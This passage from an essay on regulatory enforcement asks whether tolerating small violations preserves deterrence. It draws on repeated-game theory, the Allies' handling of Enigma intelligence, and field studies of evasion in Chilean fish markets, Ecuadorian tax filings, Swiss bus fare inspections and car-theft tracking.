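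### When tolerance stops helping

A regulator that can punish small projects harshly enough does better than a tolerant one. A probe that isn't caught is worth 3.2 to the experimenter, 2 in direct gain and 1.2 in information. If the experimenter has a 0.5 chance of being caught and loses F when caught, the probe's expected value is 0.5 × 3.2 − 0.5 × F, which is negative once F is above 3.2. Nobody then probes or learns anything, and the harm falls from 1 to 0. Tolerance makes sense only if the regulator can't impose or collect such a penalty, as premise 5 assumes.

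Whether tolerance helps also depends on experimenters' initial belief, b. If b is below 0.125, a large project is worthwhile without any probe, so there is no deterrence for tolerance to preserve. At b = 0.1, expected harm is 65 under tolerance and 63.9 under intervention, because a long-reach regulator that stops a probe at least deters that experimenter. If b is above 0.76, a probe isn't worthwhile even with the original penalty of 1, and a regulator that always intervenes suffers no harm. Tolerance helps only when b is between those two values, where experimenters fear the regulator enough to avoid large projects but not small ones.

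The comparison so far limits each experimenter to one small project. But under a tolerant regulator, an experimenter has no reason to stop at one, and each further project is worth another 2. By the thirty-sixth project, tolerance has done more harm than intervening would have.

Either of two changes to the example would remove the problem. If the short-reach regulator stopped 38 per cent of large projects instead of 30, those projects would lose money even for an experimenter that knew the regulator's reach was short, so the regulator would have no reason to hide it. The example also assumes that a regulator good at detecting small projects is good at stopping large ones. If a local inspectorate caught the small ones and an unrelated intelligence service stopped the large ones, an experimenter would learn nothing about the service by testing the inspectorate, so the inspectorate could punish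 every small violation it found.

### How much tolerance is enough?

A regulator doesn't have to tolerate everything. Suppose experimenters think that a long-reach regulator lets each small project pass with probability t. A short-reach regulator is always silent. After n silences in a row, the odds of long reach against short have fallen from 1 to tⁿ, so the belief in long reach is

b = tⁿ / (1 + tⁿ).

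This stays at or above 0.125 as long as tⁿ is at least 1/7. (At exactly 0.125 the experimenter is indifferent, and I assume it then avoids large projects.) Deterrence lasts through 18 silences when t = 0.9, but only 2 when t = 0.5. For it to last through 100, the regulator would have to let about 98 per cent of small projects pass.

The regulator can be much stricter, though, against an experimenter that can run only one probe, stopping six in seven small projects at random. One silence then lowers the belief to exactly 0.125. Expected harm is 0.57, compared with 1 under full tolerance, because the long-reach regulator now prevents most of the small projects too. The penalty needed to deter probes altogether also falls, from 3.2 to about 2.7, because the experimenter no longer learns anything it can profit from, so a little tolerance combined with a firm penalty works better than either alone.

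Regulators that miss some small projects create this ambiguity without deliberately tolerating any. The letter t can stand for the chance that a long-reach regulator stays silent for any reason, including a miss. If it misses 20 per cent of small projects and stops the rest, t is 0.2, and deterrence survives one silence but not two. The case for deliberate tolerance is therefore strongest for a regulator that hardly ever misses a small project, if experimenters know this, and for one facing experimenters who can probe cheaply and often.

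### Why a capable regulator won't hold back

A long-reach regulator that has just detected a small project has little reason to tolerate it. If it intervenes, it prevents a harm of 1 and deters the large project by showing its strength. If it holds back, the harm is 1 at best, and 11 if the experimenter mistakes its restraint for weakness.

Only a weak regulator, one with short reach, benefits from tolerance. Its expected harm falls from 71 to 1, while a strong regulator's rises by 1. Tolerance is therefore worthwhile before anyone knows which type the regulator will be, but a regulator that has caught a small project already knows. So the rule has to come from someone who decides earlier or who cares about many cases at once, such as a legislature, or a ministry with twenty regional offices of very different quality.

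Keeping to the rule is harder than in inspector leadership because outsiders can count inspections but not tolerated violations. Besides submitting to private review by a court or an auditor, the regulator could open its files years later or divide the work so that the people who detect small violations cannot act on them and those who can act never hear of them.

Sometimes a regulator tolerates violations because it wants something from the violator. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models two states that spy on each other. A state that discovers the other's spies can let them carry on or expose them, which ends both normal relations and its own spying. If the relationship is valuable enough, both states overlook spying below a tacit threshold, and their spies stay below it. Each state holds back in every round out of self-interest. Neither is hiding what it can detect,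 and the spies may know that the other side has noticed them. A regulator that sees this restraint and concludes that the states are protecting their detection methods may be wrong, because they may just want to stay on good terms.

### The arms-control theory of using what you know

The general theory of when to use private information came out of work on arms control. Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied gradual disarmament negotiations under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Neither side knew what an agreement would be worth to it, because it was unsure of the other's arsenal and weapons production. Each could learn only by watching what the other did. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information, vol 1* (Aumann 1995) collects the papers.

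Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* sets out the standard model. Two players play the same game repeatedly, and one player's gain is the other's loss. At the start, chance picks either game A, with probability p, or game B, and only the informed player finds out which. After each round both players see the moves, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs.

Let u(p) be what the informed player can secure per round by ignoring its information and playing the average of the two games. Aumann and Maschler proved that over a long game it can secure exactly cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. To picture it, draw the graph of u and stretch a string tightly over the top. In symbols,

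cav u(p) = max Σ λₛ u(pₛ), subject to Σ λₛ pₛ = p,

where the λₛ are probabilities that add up to 1. The informed player acts at first in a way that depends partly on what it knows, which moves the other side's belief from p to one of the values pₛ. After that it ignores its information for the rest of the game. It can produce any spread of beliefs it likes, provided that they average out to p.

The informed player can't do better because the other side is learning. The uninformed player's belief goes up or down from round to round, but its average change is zero, so the squares of all the changes over the whole game add up to at most p(1 − p) on average. If the belief starts at 0.5, that limit is 0.25. An informed player that moved the belief by 0.1 each time could therefore do so at most 25 times on average, even in a game of a million rounds. In almost every round, it has to behave nearly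 as if it knew nothing. In a game of n rounds, its average gain exceeds cav u(p) by at most a constant divided by √n (Tomala, 2021, *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*).

Two of Renault's examples make good enforcement problems, although Renault gives them only as tables of numbers. In one of them, the regulator has detection equipment that works on only one of two routes. It knows which, and the experimenter thinks that it is route 1 with probability p. Each round the regulator sends its one team to a route and the experimenter uses a route. The regulator gains 1 if they meet where the equipment works. These are its average gains if it ignores what it knows:

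| | Experimenter on route 1 | Experimenter on route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Team on route 1 | p | 0 |
| Team on route 2 | 0 | 1 − p |

If the team goes to route 1 with probability x, the regulator catches the experimenter with probability xp on route 1 and (1 − x)(1 − p) on route 2. The two are equal when x = 1 − p, so u(p) = p(1 − p). This function is already concave, so cav u equals u and the regulator should never use its information. From an even start, it should toss a coin each round to choose the route. This wastes half its patrols on a route where the equipment doesn't work, but it catches the experimenter a quarter of the time in every round. If it always sent the team to the right route, it would catch the experimenter half the time in the first round and never again, so by the third round it would have made fewer catches on average than by tossing a coin.

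In the other example, dangerous material is at one of two sites, and the regulator has one guard, who stops anyone who comes. The regulator knows which site holds the material, and the experimenter assigns probability p to site 1. The regulator loses 1 if the experimenter reaches the material.

| | Experimenter goes to site 1 | Experimenter goes to site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at site 1 | 0 | −(1 − p) |
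| Guard at site 2 | −p | 0 |

A regulator that ignored its information would post the guard at site 1 with probability p and lose p(1 − p) on average, so u(p) = −p(1 − p). This function is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between, so its concave envelope, cav u, is 0 everywhere. The regulator should therefore use its information fully and put the guard where the material is. The experimenter soon works out which site that is but can do nothing with the knowledge.

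Before intervening, the regulator should consider what an experimenter could do differently with what the intervention reveals. An experimenter that learns where the detection equipment works can avoid those places, but knowing about the guard would not help it get past.

Renault also has an example in which the informed player should reveal part of what it knows. When the other side's belief starts at one-half, the informed player secures nothing by revealing everything or by concealing everything, but it secures 1 per round by acting so that the belief moves to either one-quarter or three-quarters. The policy of stopping six small projects in seven similarly splits a belief of 0.5 into certainty of long reach, with probability 3/7, and a belief of 0.125, with probability 4/7.

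Tomala shows that the same stretched string solves a problem called Bayesian persuasion, in which one side commits in advance to a rule for what it will disclose. Suppose experimenters put a probability of only 0.1 on the regulator having long reach, so that large projects are worthwhile for them and the expected harm from those projects is 64. The regulator could let an outside examiner test its reach, and bind the examiner to announce short reach in two-ninths of the cases where it finds it and to say nothing otherwise. An experimenter that hears nothing then raises its probability of long reach to 0.125 and avoids large projects. The expected harm from large projects falls to 14, all of it from the cases where the examiner speaks. Silence deters experimenters because the examiner would sometimes have announced short reach if it had found it. I doubt that many agencies would agree to this,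 but it shows that a regulator too weak to benefit from tolerance may still benefit from sometimes disclosing its weakness.

The theory also explains why a regulator needs commitment to keep some secrets but not others. In the game with two routes, the regulator is worse off if the experimenter learns where its equipment works, whichever route that is, so it will hide this without being bound to. A regulator with long reach gains when experimenters learn of that reach, so it will keep quiet only if a rule binds it. Secrecy about where or how a regulator detects things is therefore much easier to sustain than secrecy about how strong it is.

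The theory applies only if the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs. But an experimenter arrested on route 1 knows at once that the equipment works there, so the regulator has to hold back its arrests until the end or make them look like luck.

### Acting on a secret without losing it

Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, works out how often someone with secret knowledge should use it when doing so can give it away. In each round, the informed player either guesses correctly about the opponent, which is worth 1, or deliberately guesses wrong. The opponent assumes the player guesses with some unknown chance of success, and updates its estimate of that chance after every round. Once the estimate passes a threshold c, the opponent ends the interaction for good.

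Suppose the opponent starts as if it had seen 1 success in 9 tries and will end the game once the success rate exceeds 20 per cent. One success brings the record to 2 in 10, which is just acceptable, but a second straight away would end the game. The informed player can take that second success now, or fail four times on purpose and then succeed again. Wang shows that a sufficiently patient player repeats this five-round cycle for ever, while an impatient one takes the success and lets the game end. A player is patient enough if its discount factor δ is above about 0.86, the solution to 1 = δ⁴ + δ⁵. With other starting records, players of middling patience pause once, take two more successes and then let the game end.

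Patience here can also mean confidence that the secret will last. Wang mentions organisations that make everyone change passwords every year even if nobody has broken in, which cuts short the plans of any intruder waiting for the right moment. If a regulator had a one-in-six chance each round of losing its detection method because technology moves on or violators change their habits, its patience would be below the dividing line, and it should use the method while it still works.

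Wang acknowledges that the opponent in the paper is mechanical. A real one would notice the repeated pattern of four failures followed by a success. Wang also suggests letting the stakes vary, in which case the informed player should save its successes for the rounds that matter most. A tolerant regulator lets small projects go for a similar reason.

*Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith 2024) replaces the mechanical opponent with one that thinks ahead. A spy may or may not be able to listen to a target. The target would like to communicate honestly but can mislead a possible listener at a cost c. The spy can act on what it hears, which reveals that it can listen, or behave as if it had heard nothing. The model has no equilibrium in which a listening spy never acts on what it hears. If the target were sure that the spy would hold back, it would speak freely, and the spy would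 then do better by acting.

Instead, the target grows less suspicious with each quiet round and speaks more openly, until the spy can no longer resist acting. If c is 0.2 and the target's suspicion starts at 50 per cent, one quiet round lowers it to 37.5 per cent at most, a second to 22 per cent and a third to 2 per cent. Once suspicion is at or below c, the target is completely honest and a listening spy is certain to act. The tennis player Andre Agassi, whom Bils and colleagues quote, could read an opponent's serve but ignored what he knew for most of a match so that he could use it on the deciding points.

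This kind of patience is risky for a regulator. A spy wants the target to relax, but a regulator that lulls an experimenter into attempting a large project has to be very sure of stopping it. With the figures used earlier, even a long-reach regulator fails one time in ten, for an expected loss of 10. The short-reach regulator that benefits from tolerance is weak and wants to look as though it might be strong. Wang remarks that feigned ignorance is in a sense the reverse of a reputation for toughness, because a strong player wants to look weak.

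People aren't always good at holding back, even when it pays. Lee (2023), in *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains*, ran an experiment with a two-stage game of hide-and-seek. There is a known chance that the seeker can see where the hider has gone. Finding the hider helps the seeker and hurts the hider in both stages, and the hider can refuse to play the second. Suppose there are four hiding places, half of all seekers can see, and those who can see always go to the right place. If the seeker finds the hider in the first stage, the probability that the seeker can see rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the hider has more reason to quit. If the first stage is worth little, a seeker who can see should therefore choose as if blind and wait for the second.

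Many of Lee's seekers failed to wait. They mostly predicted correctly how suspicious the hiders would become, but took the early gain anyway and ended up worse off. Some people were much better at waiting than others, and practice helped only moderately. The hiders judged the risk correctly and mostly responded well to it.

People seem able to hide what they know when they try. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, an experiment with 1,001 adults, players saw the answer to a game of Battleship or Hangman and then had to play as if they hadn't. They took about as many guesses as people who really didn't know and hesitated in the right places. Other people couldn't tell the difference. But these players were told to pretend, while Lee's seekers had a reward in front of them. An inspector who has found a small violation, and may have a target for closed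 cases, is in the same position as those seekers. This is another reason to write a policy of tolerance into rules instead of leaving it to the judgement of whoever finds the violation.

### What the Allies did with Enigma

The best-known case is the Allied reading of enemy codes, including German Enigma messages, in the Second World War. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), an article on a history blog, explains that protecting this secret was not the reason the Luftwaffe's 1940 raid on Coventry went ahead, although many people believe Britain let the city be bombed for that purpose.

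The actual rules, set out in the War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) and agreed between the United States and Britain for the Pacific and Asia, required commanders to disguise any action based on Ultra so that the enemy couldn't trace it to the source. Before attacking a ship or position that only Ultra had revealed, they had to send out reconnaissance or arrange some other cover. Orders to lower units could not contain the exact time or place of an enemy operation if only Ultra had supplied it. Pilots were to be told only what the Allies might have learned another way, in case they were captured.

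Under the regulations, "momentary tactical advantage" was not a sufficient reason to risk the source, because a suspicious enemy would change its codes and the Allies would lose sight of its operations on every front. But most of the text is about how to act safely, and the Allies often acted on decrypts. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) describes how the British used them to steer convoys away from German submarines in the second half of 1941. Sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month to 120,000, and the policy saved about 350 ships. In the Mediterranean, decrypts guided attacks on the ships supplying Rommel's army in North Africa. Before and during the British offensive of late 1941, losses rose from 20 to 50 per cent of the ships that sailed.

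Losses on that scale ought to have been evidence that the codes were broken. Suppose an Axis officer expected 20 per cent of ships to be sunk if the codes were safe and 50 per cent if they were broken, and initially put the chance that they were broken at 10 per cent. Each sinking would multiply the odds of broken codes by 2.5, and each safe arrival would multiply them by 0.625. After ten ships, five of them lost, he should have put the chance at about 51 per cent. But the officer could think of plenty of other explanations, such as spies in the ports or more aircraft on Malta, and if a reconnaissance plane had flown overhead just before an attack, he could attribute the attack to that.

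Meyer recounts in *Der Fall WICHER* that in 1939 the Germans found decrypts showing that a Polish organisation had been reading Enigma. Neither the documents nor the interrogations revealed how, so the Germans made some changes to their procedures and dropped the matter. In 1943, more evidence about the Poles and strong signs that the British and Americans were reading the German navy's messages caused a crisis over the security of the codes. The British were still reading important German ciphers in 1944.

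The autumn of 1942 showed what the Allies stood to lose if they couldn't read Enigma. German submarines returned to the North Atlantic with a new key that the British couldn't read, and Hinsley reports a huge increase in shipping losses until the codebreakers solved it in December.

Enigma supports tolerating small violations less than it seems to, though it is often the first example people give. The Allies wanted the Germans to keep using a cipher the Allies could read, just as a regulator might want smugglers to keep using a route it watches. They weren't trying to deter anyone. This is the game with two routes, where the case for concealment is strong. Their main tool was a cover story, which let them sink a ship and still protect the source. A regulator could do the same by sending a routine inspection to a site it already knows about. It would have to be careful in court, where the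 defence can ask how an investigation really began, but it would usually give up much less than by leaving the violation alone.

### Silence and capacity

Experimenters also draw conclusions when they have done nothing to provoke a response. In Lukyanov's model, each missed audit makes the firm more inclined to think its inspector is short of capacity, and the effect is larger when the firm expects a capable inspector to be trying harder. If a constrained inspector manages an audit in 2 per cent of periods and a capable one manages 80 per cent at full effort, a missed audit multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by 0.98/0.2, or 4.9. At low effort the capable inspector manages only 20 per cent, and a missed audit multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.8, or about 1.2.

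Enough missed audits lead to what Lukyanov calls a capacity trap, in which the firm violates despite a capable inspector's full effort. If the players care about the future, the theorem guarantees the trap only after a very long run of missed audits. With the figures above, initial odds of 1 to 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, 61 missed audits in a row are enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee requires 575, or nearly 48 years of monthly audits. Lukyanov stresses that these are limits from the proof and that the trap could begin much sooner.

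An audit that finds nothing has the opposite effect. If a capable inspector would be working at full effort, a clean audit cuts the odds that the inspector is constrained to one-fortieth of what they were, and it takes three missed audits to undo that. A regulator can therefore show strength without catching anyone. A clean audit shows that the inspector can turn up, without revealing which violations the inspector would have recognised. For a regulator that wants to hide its methods but not its strength, frequent visible audits may work better than tolerance.

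The regulator can also make a missed audit less informative by narrowing the gap between its best and worst inspectors. Suppose there are two systems in which half the inspectors are constrained and the firm initially expects an audit with probability 0.41. In the first, constrained inspectors carry out audits 2 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent. In the second, the regulator has moved resources from the strong offices to the weak ones, and the figures are 12 and 70 per cent. After one missed audit, the probability the firm assigns to an audit falls to 0.15 in the first system but only to 0.27 in the second.

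## Do violators learn from the enforcement they see?

In Lukyanov's model, a firm learns from its audit record only how often to expect audits. Real violators also see where inspectors look and what they let pass. Studies of fish markets and tax returns find that violators adapt to what they see, sometimes within weeks. Other studies find that visible enforcement makes people behave better, at least for a while.

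### Learning the inspector's method

Every September, while Pacific hake are breeding, Chile bans catching or selling them. Vendors in street markets often sell them anyway. In 2015 the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, let two economists randomise which groups of vendors its inspectors would visit, how often and how predictably. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports the results. The trial covered 280 markets in central Chile, outside Santiago, where vendors work in 106 groups. Each group sets up in different neighbourhoods on fixed days of the week. The economists assigned 83 of the groups to inspections. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

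To find out what vendors were really selling, the economists sent 29 "mystery shoppers", mostly women between 40 and 50 who looked like ordinary customers, to try to buy hake on about 900 visits to stalls. In markets where Sernapesca inspected and did nothing else, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 18 percentage points more than in markets without inspections. But some vendors were hiding their hake or passing it off as frozen. With those vendors included, the difference was only 13 points and could be due to chance, so a regulator that judged by the fish on display would have overestimated its success.

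The vendors who hid hake kept it in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed they had bought it before the ban. The law forbade all hake sales in September, but inspectors were much less likely to fine a vendor whose fish was on ice. Many of these vendors told the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without freezers were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), an earlier version of the study, tracks how the practice spread. Among vendors selling hake, 1.5 per cent used ice at the start of September, 53 per cent by the middle of the month, and 71 per cent in the last week. Part of that rise may have come from open sellers who stopped selling hake, which would leave a larger share of vendors using ice among those who remained.

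Once inspections had begun, the shoppers found no hidden or iced hake in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. In uninspected markets closer than that, 4 per cent of vendors used one of these tricks. Vendors apparently learn from inspections of other people's stalls.

Visits from inspectors can teach a vendor how likely a fine is, which may discourage selling, and how to avoid one, which encourages it. Suppose a day's hake is worth 10 and the fine is 100. A vendor who puts the chance of an inspection at 5 per cent expects to lose 5 in fines and sells openly. After a few visits the estimate rises to 20 per cent, the expected fine is 20, and selling openly no longer pays. But the vendor has also noticed that inspectors are lenient about hake kept on ice. Ice costs 2 a day and avoids 70 per cent of fines, so the expected fine drops to 6 and selling is worth 10 −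 2 − 6 = 2. The vendor starts selling again, and stops only if the estimated chance of an inspection rises above about 27 per cent.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model follows this logic, which is why they varied the timing of inspections. Inspectors visited some groups of vendors on the same days every week and others on days the vendors couldn't predict. Separately, inspectors visited some groups once a week and others twice.

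| Type of inspection | Change in share of stalls selling any hake, relative to uninspected markets |
|---|---|
| Predictable days | −6 points |
| Unpredictable days | −19 points |
| Two visits a week | −7 points |
| One visit a week | −16 points |

The gap between predictable and unpredictable visits is statistically significant (p = 0.036). Vendors who knew which day inspectors would come could sell hake on another day in another neighbourhood. Unpredictable visits cost Sernapesca 10 per cent more to run, because staff had to be on call, but they cost only $4.51 per hake saved, compared with $13.11 for predictable visits.

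The result for frequency is weaker. Two visits a week did worse than one, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). In the earlier version, hiding was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other combination, which hints at the mechanism. Even if the effect is real, it may not last. In the economists' simulation of 30 periods, frequent visits do worse than infrequent ones only between periods 12 and 24. After that, the vendors have learned every trick, and extra visits only deter them. The advice to hold back some inspections therefore suits regulators enforcing a month-long ban better than those who face the same experimenters for years.

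The experiment is good evidence for premise 2 of the argument for tolerance, but it doesn't support tolerance itself. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak varied when and how often inspectors visited, but not whether they acted on what they found. The best results came from inspectors who turned up without warning and fined people. Inspectors informally tolerated only one thing, fish on ice, and it became the vendors' favourite way around the ban.

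Sernapesca also tried telling customers about the ban through letters, flyers and posters, without inspecting the vendors. This cut hake sales by about 13 percentage points, and none of the vendors who faced only the publicity hid or iced their fish, since they had no inspections to evade. *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of public policy, reports that the government has since expanded the campaigns and that Sernapesca has made its inspections less predictable.

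### Learning what goes unchecked

Tax offices have a similar problem, because they can check some lines of a return much more easily than others. In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority emailed nearly 8,000 firms to ask them to correct their returns. The firms had reported less revenue than appeared in the authority's other sources, such as their customers' filings and credit card records. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) tracked how the firms responded in *Dodging the Taxman*.

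Between 11 and 19 per cent of the firms filed a new return, depending on the round of emails. Some of the others never got the message, but the low response also suggests that firms didn't fear the authority much. By law it could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it couldn't afford to do.

The first round of emails didn't mention the size of the gap between the revenue a firm had declared and the revenue the authority had found, but the next two rounds did. Among firms that raised their reported revenue, those that knew the figure added about 93 cents for each dollar of the gap, while those that had to guess added 36 cents. But in every round they also raised their reported costs, by an average of 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. In the authority's sample letter, a firm has declared $190,500 and the authority has found $255,300.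 On these averages, that firm would add about $60,000 of revenue and $58,000 of costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only a little over $2,000. Firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", a line the authority could check only with a full audit.

Carrillo and colleagues had no randomly chosen control group, so they compared each firm's returns before and after the email. That seems reasonable, because firms that got no email almost never changed an old return. The business years covered by the returns were also over, so the firms could change only what they reported. It is harder to tell how many of the new costs were false. A firm that hides revenue may also leave out real costs, to avoid looking suspiciously unprofitable, and can put them back once the revenue is discovered.

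Many firms used the figure to work out how much revenue they had to admit. In the two rounds that gave it, 39 and 35 per cent of the firms that amended their returns matched it exactly, even though the authority's sources were incomplete and true revenue was probably higher. But keeping the figure secret wouldn't have helped, because firms that had to guess admitted less and offset nearly all of it anyway. The firms probably knew already that costs were hard to check, so Ecuador is better evidence that evaders move to what is hard to check than that the emails showed them where to move. Carrillo and colleagues point to a similar case in the Philippines, where a campaign against one way of avoiding customs duty pushed importers towards another.

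Full audits can have the opposite effect, because the tax office also learns from them. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) studied a British programme that had audited more than 53,000 tax returns at random. Audited people reported more tax for five years afterwards, and the whole increase came from people whose audits had found errors. The effect lasted longer for stable kinds of income. They conclude that an audit limits later lying because it gives the tax office a figure to check later returns against. Someone whose pension was £12,000 in the audited year can't plausibly report £3,000 the next year, whereas a freelance musician's income could fall that much.

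Companies may draw a different lesson. DeBacker and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that American corporations avoided tax more aggressively for a few years after an audit and then cut back sharply. This fits firms that think another audit is unlikely soon and worry as the next one comes due. If so, they were learning the audit schedule, much like the vendors in Chile, and a tax office could remove the pattern by making a second audit as likely in the first year as in the fifth.

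### Seeing the inspector

A bus passenger without a ticket who spots a uniformed inspector can quickly buy one or get off. Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, studied 178,686 inspections that PostAuto, Switzerland's largest regional bus operator, carried out in 2025. Inspectors in uniform caught 0.156 fewer fare dodgers an hour than inspectors in plain clothes, a reduction of about 26 per cent relative to the average of 0.6.

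PostAuto didn't assign the uniforms at random, so the researchers used a machine-learning method to compare inspections in similar circumstances, accounting for factors such as local population, travel-pass ownership and recent inspections on the line. Only 7 per cent of their observations involved uniforms. If inspectors tended to wear them on lines where more people pay, for reasons missing from the data, the true effect is smaller.

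The study counts the people inspectors catch, though, not everyone who evades the fare. Suppose inspectors in plain clothes catch 60 people in 100 hours and inspectors in uniform catch 44. The 16 fewer catches could mean that the uniform deterred 16 people, who bought tickets when they saw it, or that it helped them get away, by warning them to get off and ride free on the next bus. Wallimann and colleagues also calculate where PostAuto should use each kind of inspection, and recommend plain clothes in 92 per cent of cases. But their calculation maximises catches per hour, and a company that mainly wants people to pay might prefer more uniforms.

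Car thieves face the reverse situation when the protection is invisible. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police find a stolen car. A visible steering lock may just send the thief to the next car, but a thief who knows only that some cars have transmitters has to worry about all of them. If 2 per cent of cars have a transmitter, someone who steals 50 cars a year has a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one car that has one.

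Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, and that other crime didn't change appreciably, which suggests that the thieves didn't simply switch to other crimes. Ayres and Levitt also estimated that the people who installed Lojack got less than a tenth of the total benefit, with most of the rest going to other car owners. The thieves had learned that the police could trace some cars, but they didn't know which ones to avoid.

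### Deterrence after the inspectors leave

Offending often stays low for a while after a burst of enforcement ends. Sherman, who recommended publicising crackdowns and ending them quietly, called this residual deterrence. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) gives examples. American bread makers cut their mark-ups after the Department of Justice prosecuted others for fixing prices. Paper mills released less pollution into rivers after the Environmental Protection Agency fined other mills nearby. Unlike the uninspected fish vendors in Chile, these mills behaved better after learning from someone else's punishment.

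Dilmé and Garrett explain the pattern with a version of the inspection game in which firms see only convictions. A regulator that has stopped inspecting pays a cost to start again, because it must hire specialists or study an unfamiliar industry. When it convicts a firm, the others know that it was inspecting and suspect that it still is, since stopping would mean paying that cost again later. Few of them then offend. As time passes without another conviction, they think it more likely that the regulator has stopped, and offending climbs back to its old level until the next conviction reduces it again.

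The recovery can be slow when few firms offend, because firms then can't conclude much from a lack of convictions. If a share α of firms offend in each period, and the regulator would convict any offender it inspected, a period without a conviction multiplies the odds that it is inspecting by 1 − α. Suppose firms put the chance that it is inspecting at 60 per cent just after a conviction. After ten periods without another, the chance is still about 50 per cent if 4 per cent of firms offend in each period, but only 14 per cent if 20 per cent do.

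Long-lasting deterrence isn't necessarily a sign of a good regulator. Write y for the regulator's reward from a conviction, k for the cost of inspecting for one period, S for the cost of starting again and δ for the discount factor. Before a conviction, and again once its effect has worn off, the share of firms that offend is

α = (k + (1 − δ)S) / (y − δS).

With y = 5, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, this comes to 2 per cent if starting again is free and about 9 per cent if S is 2. A higher starting cost makes each spell of deterrence longer, because the regulator has more reason to keep going, but it also raises offending between spells. Dilmé and Garrett prove that if the regulator is patient enough, the second effect is larger, so a higher starting cost raises average offending.

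The regulator in their model aims for convictions rather than deterrence. They argue that this is often realistic, because agencies and police forces get credit for cases. In an extension, a regulator that wants only to reduce offences may still inspect, because it expects a conviction to deter other firms for a while. But in another equilibrium it never inspects, because firms would ignore any conviction. A regulator that tolerates a small violation gives up whatever residual deterrence the punishment would have produced, and that loss should be counted in premise 4's comparison of harms.

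The evidence that violators reason as the model assumes is mixed. During a six-month police crackdown on parking offences and street crime in the Georgetown area, arrests and fines rose a lot and crime fell modestly. A month after it ended, residents still thought offenders were more likely to be caught, as sensible people would if they hadn't heard it was over. But Dilmé and Garrett also cite Chen's study of the British army in the First World War, in which executions of deserters slightly reduced desertion among English soldiers, even though Chen found no rational reason for the response. In a laboratory tax game by Kastlunger and colleagues, people complied more when they were audited early rather than late, which may also have a psychological explanation.

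Dilmé and Garrett propose a way to tell these explanations apart. If people overreact to a recent conviction while the inspection rate stays the same, convictions should become rarer because fewer people offend. If the regulator really is more likely to be inspecting, convictions can become more common even as offending falls. The jump in arrests in Georgetown is therefore evidence against pure overreaction there.

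Offenders may also have moved elsewhere instead of stopping. Dilmé and Garrett mention research on drink-driving checks in which drivers may have learned to avoid a particular place but continued to drink and drive. The same could be true of any crackdown where offences were measured only where the police were.

### Which information helps evaders?

Evaders gained from information that let them change one detail and keep offending. Chilean vendors learned that inspectors went easy on ice, and some learned which day the inspectors came. Ecuadorian firms learned how much revenue the authority could see. The paper mills and car thieves learned that somebody was watching and could catch them, but not how to avoid being caught, and they offended less. This matches the theory of the guard and the detection equipment, in which the regulator should hide only what the experimenter can exploit.

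An inspector who comes often enough will eventually show people how inspections work, so presence and method can't always be separated. Changing the method may then do more good than staying away. Sernapesca could have started fining vendors for fish on ice, which would have worked even if every vendor knew about the loophole. Regulators can't always change their method, though. Ecuador's authority had no cheap way to check firms' costs, and letting firms off for understating revenue wouldn't have given it one.

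Violators can also exploit a regulator's record of past detections. New York City used its data to predict where landlords had illegally divided homes into smaller units. With these predictions, the share of followed-up complaints where inspectors found conditions bad enough to order people out rose from 13 per cent to over 70 per cent. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) study what happens when violators respond to this kind of policing in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*.

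In one model, a loophole opens and closes at random, and the regulator finds out that it is open only by catching someone using it. A far-sighted regulator keeps inspecting a little even when the loophole seems closed, to learn whether it has reopened, and these extra inspections deter people from offending. But if violators can see the same record of detections, they can work out how worried the regulator is at any moment and adjust how often they offend. The regulator then does no better than if it had ignored its data.

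In Dilmé and Garrett's model, by contrast, firms are deterred only because they can see convictions. A regulator can try to get both benefits by publicising the conviction and the penalty while temporarily withholding details that show where it is now looking. This is easier for a tax office with thousands of cases than for an arms inspectorate with three, because almost any detail about one of three cases reveals something about where the inspectorate is looking.

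The largest gap in this evidence for the argument about tolerance concerns premise 3. The studies measure how people switch between similar offences, days or places, not whether a successful small violation leads to a much larger one. The fish vendors went on selling fish, and the Ecuadorian firms went on understating the same tax. Ayres and Levitt did look at other crimes, but they were checking whether thieves had switched to other kinds of crime, not whether they had moved on to more serious ones.

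Whether evasion grows probably depends on what the violator has learned. Putting hake on ice helps a vendor sell a few more fish but doesn't help with more serious violations. A firm that discovers nobody checks its costs can overstate them to hide $5,000 or $500,000. In Ecuador, firms offset revenue corrections of hundreds of thousands of dollars almost in full this way.

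## Does leniency toward small violations make large ones less attractive?

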